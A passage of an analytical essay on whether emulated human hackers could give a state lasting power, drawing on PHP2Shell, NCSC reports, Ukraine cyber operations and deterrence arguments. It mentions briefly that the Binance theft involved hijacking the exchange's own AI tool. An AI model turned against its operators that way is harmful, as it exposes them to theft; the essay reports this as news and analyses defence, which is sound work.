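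For most of that time, the people involved kept the flaws secret while large web hosts prepared. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. The foundation released the patches the next day. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

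The first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, days before the patches, and mass activity began soon after the release, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described an exploit that "ravages servers". But the feared wave of mass break-ins did not come. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, attributes this to early patches for large hosts, the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, and luck. Millions of websites and servers still lacked the patches when he wrote.

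By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The small amount of known damage does not settle the question, because much of the alarm was about what would have happened without the preparation. The flaws were real, and somebody was exploiting them before the public had a patch.

Some of what protected PHP's users would be weaker against emulated hackers. The difficulty of writing an exploit held back ordinary attackers, but more thinking can overcome it. An intruder who had read the PHP team's private discussions in 2024 would have learned of a promising flaw two years before the patch. Whittaker suggests that the earliest attackers either stole details of the flaws or found them independently. If they found them independently, at least three parties had found the same flaws within a few months, as keeps happening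 with the Linux kernel.

The aftermath also shows how limited repair capacity is. Two days after the patches, someone published another flaw that could let attackers take over PHP servers. Nearly four weeks later, the project was still preparing the fix, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. A small group of volunteers and contractors handles such reports. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that one of them must read each report and try to reproduce it before it gets a verdict. From July to October, the group published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

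### More attacks through old weaknesses

That same autumn, attackers caused more trouble with weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency reported that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September.

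The two statements fit together if attackers were mostly ignoring the newly found flaws. Their AI agents searched for things like forgotten access keys, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes. Martin reports that the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It added that the attackers' tools were easy to detect, though future ones might be stealthier. One of the tools, ARTEX, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, so the victims included large institutions with security staff.

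This is only partly encouraging for a rival state. The NCSC can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed, and it mostly saw attackers with cheap models and borrowed tools, who didn't need zero-days while forgotten keys still worked. If a rival removed all the easy ways in, a state with emulated hackers could switch to better exploits, as other attackers seem to have done. Google's count of zero-days in use, cited by Aspen Digital, rose from about 30 a year before 2021 to roughly 85 a year since.

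Good security practice would still make attacks harder. If a stolen password is useless without a second proof of identity, and each machine accepts commands from only a few others, an intruder with one zero-day can take over only one machine. Anthropic recommends such measures because they help even when a patch arrives late.

### Slow organisations and great powers

Many organisations rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them "trailing-edge organizations". It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Even a two-week policy falls far short of the NCSC's advice to patch within hours.

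Neglecting security used to be fairly reasonable for these organisations. Vulnerable companies far outnumbered skilled attackers, so most could expect not to be attacked, and they usually spent more on security only after an attack. AI makes each attack cheaper, so being an unattractive target no longer protects them. Emulated hackers would also add to the number of attackers, but the first emulations would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour, far too much to use on a small supplier. A state would use AI agents against small suppliers and save its emulations for harder targets.

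Unlike a neglectful company, a great power already expects other states to attack it. It can also order a ministry to install a patch immediately, pay programmers to fix software that volunteers maintain, and disconnect whatever it can't fix. The British trial suggests that government bodies can fix their worst weaknesses quickly when somebody makes it a priority.

But governments have also been slow. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* attributes the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which held the files of federal employees, partly to bureaucracy and the lack of an effective management structure. A great power also depends on thousands of banks, hospitals, contractors and local electricity companies that it doesn't run. If 200 of them are connected to an important network, and each has a 99% chance of installing a critical patch on the first day, there is an 87% chance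 that at least one will be late.

So a major rival would probably share the problem of slow organisations, though unevenly. It could give its emulation program or its nuclear forces the staff and authority to act within hours, but it couldn't do that for every town's water company. Emulated hackers would find much more to break into in the ordinary economy than in the places that matter most to the balance of power, unless a neglected supplier gave them a way in.

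### Replacing weak software

Patches fix flaws one at a time, so defenders would like to remove whole kinds of flaw. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has urged software makers to adopt memory safety and containment because patching alone won't address every problem, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.

**Memory-safe languages.** Much of the world's basic software is written in C or C++, which let a faulty program write data where it shouldn't. The FFmpeg flaw that Mythos Preview found was of this kind. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the same mistake usually stops the program instead of giving an attacker control. Aspen Digital reports that memory errors typically make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft fixes in a year, and that they have fallen by half in Android phones.

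The other 30% would remain, including missing password checks and access keys left in public code. A safe language can also rest on an unsafe one. PHP programmers don't manage memory themselves, but the engine that runs their programs is written in C, and both PHP2Shell flaws were in that engine. Rewriting old code can also introduce new mistakes. In Veracode's tests, AI models produced a vulnerability in 45% of coding tasks on average, and the reasoning models of late 2025 did so in about 30%. Newer models may do better, but a rival that rewrote its software in a hurry would still have to search the new code for flaws.

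**Mathematical proof.** Programmers can go further and prove that code meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. A computer checks every step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved correct in 2009. Proving its roughly 8,700 lines of C took about 20 years of human work. An emulated mathematician running at a thousand times human speed could do that much work in about a week. Labour is also becoming a smaller obstacle for rivals without emulations, because they could use AI models, which now write long computer-checked proofs.

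Writing the right specification is harder to automate. Programmers might prove that nobody can open the household router's settings page without the password. But if the manufacturer had left in a second page for factory tests, and the specification didn't mention it, an attacker could still get in through that page even though the proof was correct. Proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as its makers describe. In 2018 researchers showed with the Spectre attacks that ordinary processors could leak secrets even from programs with no mistakes.

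**Isolation.** Defenders can also assume that some flaws will remain and limit what an intruder gains from them. A web browser, for instance, runs each page inside a compartment, so an attacker who takes over the page needs another exploit to reach the rest of the computer. Extra barriers help most when each is already strong. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each of three barriers, the chance of passing all three is 12.5%. Emulated hackers might be good enough to raise each chance to 95%, which would raise the chance of passing all three to about 86%.

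Complete disconnection is a stronger defense, but it did not prevent the cyberattack on Natanz, and banks and ministries can't do their work without connections to the public.

A country could combine these remedies, with a proven core, memory-safe programs around it and barriers between them. An attacker would then have to rely more on deceiving staff or corrupting hardware, which take time and gain less from fast thinking. But replacing a whole country's software would take many years, especially in factories and power stations, where machines last for decades, so a rival would have to begin long before anyone emulated a human.

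### Defence without emulations

A rival without emulations could still use AI agents to search its own software for flaws. According to iTnews, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, noted in 2026 that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos Preview's discoveries with cheap models that anyone can download. Flaws are easier to find once others have announced that they exist, so this probably overstates what those models would find by themselves. Still, it suggests that a state shut out of the best models could find many of the same flaws.

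Buying access to the best tools carries its own risks. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that governments will need leading AI models for their defence but should avoid becoming dependent on the firms that make them. The problem is worse if those firms belong to the country that leads in emulation. That country's government could cut off a rival's access just before attacking it. If the rival had been sending its source code to the firms' computers, it might also have given the attacker a list of its weaknesses. A downloaded model avoids both dangers but is somewhat less capable than the leading models.

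The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a British plan for AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon, whose agency is building the system, accepts that nobody yet knows how to make such agents safe enough to act alone.

Emulation could give the leader a defensive advantage that its rival would struggle to match. Chismon wants a responsible person to weigh each risky action. The leader could emulate an experienced administrator, who would consider a patch for what felt like a week and approve it after ten minutes of real time. The rival would have to either wait for a biological human, which would leave its networks vulnerable for longer, or let its AI agents act without human approval, which would lead to more accidents. During an attack by very fast hackers, a government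 might reasonably accept more accidents in order to patch sooner.

### What a six-month lag means

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity. A rival that had to rely on them would defend itself with tools about half a year old. The table converts that half-year into the hackers' thinking time and the number of 100-day operations from the earlier example that one team could finish one after another.

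| Speed-up | Thinking time in six to seven months | Operations finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 7 months | 1 or 2 |
| 100 | 50 to 58 years | 16 to 19 |
| 1,000 | 500 to 583 years | 18 to 21 |

The last column is a better measure of the danger than the centuries of thinking. Because each operation includes ten days of machine time and waiting, hackers running at a thousand times human speed finish only a couple more operations than those running at a hundred times. A team would still complete about ten times as many operations as a human team, and the state could run many teams at once.

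The rival would be exposed for longer than the lag, because a better model only finds the flaw, and people still have to fix it. Suppose a rival needs six and a half months to get a model that can find a particular flaw. If a patch then takes 71 days to release, as it took PHP's maintainers, and the fix takes another 37 days, as companies needed for their most serious problems in 2024, the total is about ten months. Even with the best model from the first day, the rival would need 108 days. In the earlier example, hackers at a thousand times human speed studied a target, found a flaw and wrote the exploit in less than five days.

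Even with equal tools, a rival would therefore need a head start of several months, as Glasswing's partners had, or much faster repairs. Disconnecting machines could cover only part of the gap. Governments could take websites offline for a day in October 2026, but no country could do without its banks for 108 days.

Epoch AI's figure compares AI models with one another, so it might not apply to emulated hackers. If emulated hackers mainly find flaws that AI models miss, the rival might not know what to fix even with the best AI model.

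## What cyber access can win, and how fast compared with other uses of the lead

If a rival needs months to repair its software, the leader can spend those months inside its networks. How much the leader can win in that time depends largely on whether the victim can reverse the effects. Stolen secrets are a more lasting gain than a blackout, which engineers can repair. The table gives rough estimates for four kinds of gain.

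| Gain | How soon it comes once hackers are inside | How long it lasts | What the victim can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Hours to weeks | Months for plans, years for designs | Change its plans, plant false files |
| Money | Minutes to take, weeks or longer to launder | Until someone freezes it | Trace it, freeze it, tighten controls |
| Disruption of industry or military command | Seconds, after long preparation | Hours to weeks | Use backups and manual controls, replace equipment |
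| Time for the leader's slower projects | As soon as the rival's work stalls | Until the rival finds and repairs the sabotage | Check its work, rebuild, hit back |

### Secrets and money

Sceptics of cyber operations mostly focus on damage rather than spying. Lohn notes that many people think the effects of cyber operations have been small and reversible, but adds that this may undervalue the steady collection of information. A government that reads a rival's instructions to its negotiators can use them the next morning. If the rival discovers the intrusion a week later, the spies lose their access but keep what they learned. Emulated analysts could also get through more of the stolen files while they were still current, which matters for files such as war plans that may be worthless in a month.

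Hacking can bring in money just as quickly. According to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026), hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacked tool, Binance's own, was the only novelty and that the other steps had needed no AI.

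Outside estimates put North Korea's economy at around $30 billion a year, so the theft was worth about a fifth of that. For a great power that produces $20 trillion a year, it would be 0.03%. The money would cover the cost of running about 18 emulations for a year at the earlier estimate of $350 million each, which is useful but hardly decisive. A participant in Grace's reading group suggested that a project able to steal faster than the world economy grows could eventually capture most new wealth. World output is roughly $110 trillion and grows by about 3% a year, so the project would need to carry out more than 500 thefts the size of Binance's every year. Few institutions hold that much in a form that thieves could move within minutes, and those not yet robbed would change how they store it long before the thefts reached that number.

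### Why damage may not turn into power

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that people who warn about cyberwar focus on what an attacker could do and seldom consider what it would gain. States use force to conquer an opponent or to hurt it until it gives way. A blackout doesn't conquer anything, and it puts little pressure on a government because engineers will probably restore the power soon and concessions made afterwards cannot recover the losses.

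Gartzke compares cyberattacks with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Japan hoped to cripple the American fleet for long enough to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia and fortify its gains. He imagines the same raid with bombs that only disable ships for hours, days or possibly weeks. Japan would have started a total war for almost no gain, unless it could also invade the American mainland. He thinks cyberattacks, like these bombs, help an attacker who is ready to follow up with conventional force.

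Threatening a cyberattack can be difficult because the victim may think the attacker is bluffing, but if the attacker proves that it has access, the victim learns where to look and can remove that access. Gartzke calls such capabilities "use and lose". American stealth aircraft, by contrast, still worked as a threat after they became public knowledge, because countermeasures were slow to develop. An anonymous attacker also has trouble winning concessions, since the victim does not know whom to give in to.

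A large force of emulated hackers might let a state demonstrate a cyber threat without losing it, as it can with stealth aircraft. A state with only one way into a rival's power grid loses it by demonstrating it, but a state with two hundred could black out one town, admit responsibility and keep most of its other ways in, as long as they relied on different flaws. The rival would know that it was vulnerable but not where. The threat would last as long as the hackers could find new ways in faster than the rival closed the old ones.

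*Correspondence*, an exchange in the journal *International Security*, quotes Lucas Kello's objection that the focus on war misses the point, because cyber operations widen the range of harm that states can do each other between war and peace. He is probably right about the range, but a state that hopes to dominate its rivals needs those harms to add up to something lasting, and Gartzke doubts that they do.

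Gartzke expects cyberattacks to be most useful to strong states facing weaker ones, because strong states have the armies to exploit a temporary advantage. If he is right, a lead in emulation would help a great power more than a small country that hopes to replace an army with hackers.

### The subversive trilemma

Cyber operations often fail to do even the damage the attacker hoped for. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer argues that this is because hackers have to work through machines that somebody else designed and controls, and have to stay hidden from victims who could throw them out. These constraints force them to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon the operation has its effect, intensity is how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches, and control is the attacker's power over the target machines and the consequences. Hackers in a hurry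 learn less about the target and make more mistakes, and those who break into more machines are more likely to be noticed.

He tested this on five Russia-linked operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. He chose them because conditions favoured the attacker. Russia had skilled hackers, spies inside Ukrainian institutions and long familiarity with Ukraine's industrial equipment.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Outcome |
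|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers disabled days before the vote | Staff restored them from backups within about 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost electricity | Power back within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost electricity at night | Power back in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | Data destroyed, about 0.5% of GDP lost |
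| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets hit | Minor, reversible disruption |

The 2015 blackout in Ukraine took the hackers about 2,300 hours of elapsed time for each hour the power was out. Maschmeyer finds that only NotPetya, a program that spread by itself and wiped the computers it reached, measurably shifted the balance of power. It also got out of control and hit organisations in 65 countries, including Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft. The United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges, and Ukraine kept moving closer to the European Union.

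The five cases fit the trilemma less neatly than Maschmeyer suggests. He treats the second blackout as slower because its hackers wanted a more severe effect, but the 31 months he counts for it include the 19 that led to the first blackout, so the second took only another year. He counts BadRabbit as well controlled, although 65% of its victims were in Russia. One group, Sandworm, carried out four of the five operations, which makes it hard to tell a general trade-off from that group's own failings.

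Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's “Subversion Trilemma”* that the view that cyber operations have limited usefulness ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) answered in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and more urgent. A state trying to exploit a temporary lead in emulation would have important and urgent goals.

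### Which limits come from a shortage of skill

Emulated hackers could shorten some of the delays seen in Ukraine. Before the 2015 blackout, Sandworm got into the power companies' office networks by email and took about five months to find a way to the control systems. It needed another 14 months to learn how to operate them. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 14 months in about ten hours, although it would need a copy of the equipment, or a very good simulation, to learn on.

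More skilled labour might also have prevented some mistakes. In 2016 Sandworm wrote a program that could, in theory, have done lasting damage by disabling the devices that protect electrical equipment. But the hackers missed that the target system reversed network addresses when it carried out commands, so their commands made no sense. In 2014 the attackers overlooked the election commission's backups. A hundred copies of a good engineer, each checking a different part of the plan, would probably have caught at least one of these errors.

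But more thinking would not have prolonged the 2015 blackout, because the companies' staff ended it by switching to manual control, which hackers cannot reach. The attackers' access was not secure either. All the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier and done nothing about it, so Maschmeyer attributes Sandworm's success mainly to luck.

| Limit on cyber operations | What emulated hackers would change |
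|---|---|
| Long preparation | They would shorten it greatly, apart from physical tests and waiting |
| Mistakes about the target | They would avoid many of them |
| Few operations at once | They could run as many as their hardware allowed |
| Discovery | They could use more varied tools, but each extra target would still add risk |
| Loss of access after use | They could replace it sooner |
| Backups, manual controls and spare parts | Very little |
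| Need for force or bargaining to exploit the damage | Nothing directly |

Attackers with emulations would still face Maschmeyer's trade-offs, but they could prepare an operation like the 2016 blackout in less time and with fewer errors, or spend the same time on a much larger one. If thinking took up 90% of the 19 months before the first blackout, as in the earlier 100-day example, speeding it up a thousandfold would cut the preparation to just under two months, which is still more than 200 hours of preparation for each hour of blackout.

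### Hacking alongside an army

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was a better test of what hacking can do when an army is ready to exploit it. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the invasion, hackers disabled modems on a satellite network that the American company Viasat owned and Ukraine's armed forces used. Viasat reported that the hackers had got in through a badly configured remote connection and overwritten data in the modems' memory. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connections, and operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The timing was consistent with Gartzke's argument, but Russia still failed to take Kyiv.

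That October, Sandworm caused another blackout in Ukraine while Russian missiles were striking the country's power stations. The security company Mandiant estimated that the group might have developed the part of the attack aimed at industrial equipment in as little as two months. This was far quicker than in 2015, which suggests that experience can relax the trilemma. But President Zelensky said that air strikes had destroyed 30% of Ukraine's power stations in just over a week. A power company cannot restore a burned-out transformer by switching to manual control.

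In December 2023, hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, and cut off about 24 million customers, some of them for days. Illia Vitiuk, a senior official in Ukraine's security service, told Reuters the hackers had been inside the company since at least May. He also said the attack had little effect on the armed forces, which did not depend on the network.

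Some digital damage is permanent. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the group Predatory Sparrow took about $90 million in cryptocurrency from the Iranian exchange Nobitex and sent it to addresses that nobody could use, apparently to destroy it. Nobitex could not restore the money from a backup, but $90 million was a small loss for a country at war.

Lohn thinks hacking's limited role in the invasion of Ukraine gives some support to the sceptics. It is fairly strong evidence about hacking by human teams, which managed one major success every few months, but weaker evidence about an attacker who could have that kind of success against fifty companies in one morning.

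### Many intrusions used together

Human hackers cannot easily keep many intrusions ready at once, because they lose old ones while working on new ones. If a force gains *a* new intrusions a month and loses a fraction *m* of its stock each month to discovery and routine updates, the stock levels off at *a*/*m*. With two new intrusions a month and monthly losses of 10%, it levels off at 20. At the same loss rate, a force that gained 200 a month would level off at 2,000. It would take about two years to get close to 2,000, but it would have 200 after the first month.

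Suppose that 60% of them work on the day of the attack. The smaller force then disables 12 sites and the larger one 1,200. If the victim has enough crews to repair 30 sites at a time and each repair takes six hours, the 12 sites are working again the same day, but repairing all 1,200 takes ten days. The delay could be much longer if the attack also stopped the telephones and fuel deliveries that the crews rely on. Many brief failures could therefore add up to a long one, which weakens Gartzke's claim that victims will recover quickly.

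However, the larger force has to keep all those intrusions secret, and a victim that discovers one may search for the rest. A mass attack also uses up most of the stock in one day. The leader would then have ten days to take advantage of the rival's confusion, and probably much poorer access after that.

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), of RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". He gave the extreme example of an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to launch a cyberattack in return. He asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people. Copies of emulated hackers would bring a similar sudden gain in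 capability.

Mitre presents this as a possibility and does not explain how such a strike would reach every system that could hit back. He also says that, historically, adopting a military technology well has mattered more than getting it first. The leader in emulation might be slow to reorganise its armed forces around its new hackers, while a rival put ordinary AI agents to work everywhere.

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. They count it among weapons that might give a state "subnuclear dominance", the ability to subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. A nuclear-armed victim could still threaten to destroy the attacker.

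To remove that threat, hackers would have to disable the victim's nuclear forces as well. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI could not do this reliably against a well-prepared state. Attackers cannot rehearse on the real system. Defenders can disconnect their launchers from outside networks, move them at random, set up decoys and keep other ways to deliver a bomb. If a rival had 100 independent launchers and the attacker had a 99% chance of disabling each, the chance of disabling them all would be 37%. A government would have to be desperate to attack at those odds, and it would not know that the true figure was 99%.

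### Holding a rival back

Hacking might also win power indirectly, by delaying a rival while the leader finishes a slower project. Suppose the leader needs five years to build a weapon that nobody else can counter, and its closest rival will have emulations of its own in two. The hackers must delay the rival by three years, which takes six successful acts of sabotage if each one sets the rival back six months. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 26%. If each has a 95% chance, it is 74%. The chance of success would probably fall with each attempt, as the rival learned.

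The leader's other emulations could help by speeding up work on the weapon. If they cut the five years to four, the hackers would need four successes instead of six. So sabotage works best when the slow project is nearly finished, and it is a poor substitute for research when the project has barely begun.

Maschmeyer thinks cyber operations are most promising in two settings. One is a long, low-stakes contest between unequal opponents, where an operation may take decades to produce results. The other is a rivalry between nuclear powers, such as the United States and China, where ordinary force is too dangerous. A leader in brain emulation trying to delay a nuclear-armed rival would be in the second setting, but Maschmeyer expects cyber operations to have only a marginal effect on the balance of power, even under ideal conditions. That estimate is based on human hackers. Emulated hackers should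 do better, but nobody can yet measure by how much.

### Retaliation by physical means

A victim of hacking can respond with military force. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza and said that Hamas's hackers had been working there. Emulated hackers would be much easier to find than people with laptops, because early emulations would need enormous computers, which a state might have at only a few sites. If a missile takes half an hour to arrive, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would have about three weeks of subjective time to respond. It would not have time to escape over the network, since copying a ten-petabyte mind over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes 93 days of real time.

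Copies saved elsewhere would survive a strike, but they would be useless until the leader had replaced the computers.

Rivals might attack even if the leader had no real prospect of disarming them. In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what national leaders believe about a technology, so the fear of a disarming strike could prompt a preventive attack. Miles Brundage adds that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues recall a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

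Mueller points out that victims may be unable to tell who carried out sabotage and other covert attacks, which weakens the threat of punishment. Secrecy would protect the leader less as its operations grew, because very few states could carry out a thousand break-ins at once. Maschmeyer's later book, as summarised in a Lawfare review, finds that cyber operations are often less effective than older forms of subversion and sometimes carry a greater risk of escalation.

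Instead of attacking, a frightened rival could prepare to ride out the leader's breakthrough. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to prepare in this way for an adversary's AI breakthrough, by making its own AI industry more resilient and developing countermeasures. A state behind in emulation could do much the same with backups, spare equipment and manual controls. These are fairly cheap, already work against human hackers, and might make the state's leaders less inclined to launch missiles in a panic.

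### Other uses of the same minds

Every emulation that hacks could be doing something else. The next table compares the main alternatives, using rough guesses for a state that has just begun to run fast emulations.

| Use | What the emulations must wait for | Time to a first useful result |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the emulations | Test runs on their own computers | Days to months |
| Spying | Machine time and a way in | Days to weeks |
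| Persuasion | People who listen and decide at human speed | Hours for one official, months for an electorate |
| Trading | Prices to move | Weeks to months |
| Sabotage | A way in, physical tests and the right moment | Weeks to months |
| Weapons design | Construction and test firing | Years |

**Improving the emulations.** Lohn expects AI to affect cyber conflict early because cyber conflict is digital and gives quick feedback. Improving the software that runs emulations is also digital work, and the software's owner can test changes without breaking into anything or provoking anyone. Better software also lets the same hardware run more minds, which can then help with every other task.

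Shulman's growth equation can be used to roughly estimate how much research a state would lose by hacking. Suppose a state has 200 emulations, and the number its hardware can run doubles every three months if they all work on efficiency. After a year it has 3,200. If half of them hack throughout the year instead, each doubling takes six months and the state ends up with 800. If only 5% hack, it ends up with about 2,800. So the state could run a small team of hackers from the start without losing much growth, but a large team would slow it greatly. The loss would be smaller if efficiency improvements soon became hard to find.

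**Trading.** The Medallion fund, probably the most successful in history, earned an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. Its managers kept it to roughly $10 billion because larger trades would have moved prices against them. A fund of that size with that return makes about $6.6 billion a year, slightly more than the Binance thieves took, and can do so again the next year without prompting an FBI investigation. Emulated traders might struggle to match it, since they would compete with fast AI systems and would have to wait for markets to move. But legal profit would still appeal to a state that can also borrow and tax.

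In Grace's reading group, Christiano said AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal other people's. A great power has less to fear from confiscation than a firm does, so production is even more attractive to it.

To persuade a foreign minister, a fast emulation could spend what felt like a week preparing for a ten-minute conversation, but the minister would still need time to think and talk to colleagues. Copies could speak to millions of citizens at once, but elections come on fixed dates. Persuasion can be open and friendly, so it may bring results before hacking does, without being a hostile act.

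**Weapons design.** Building and test firing weapons would still take years, however fast the engineers thought, as in the earlier example of the ten-year project. This comparison favours hacking the most, and the original argument relies on it.

Hacking is probably the fastest hostile use of the lead, but the leader's first large gain would more likely come from improving its own emulations. Within hacking, spying would bring gains sooner than sabotage. The leader would still have a reason to start hacking at once, because its rivals would be patching their software and an intrusion that was easy this month might be impossible by next year. It could spare 5% of its emulations with little loss, and these would be enough to begin copying secrets while the rest worked on lowering the cost of running more hackers.
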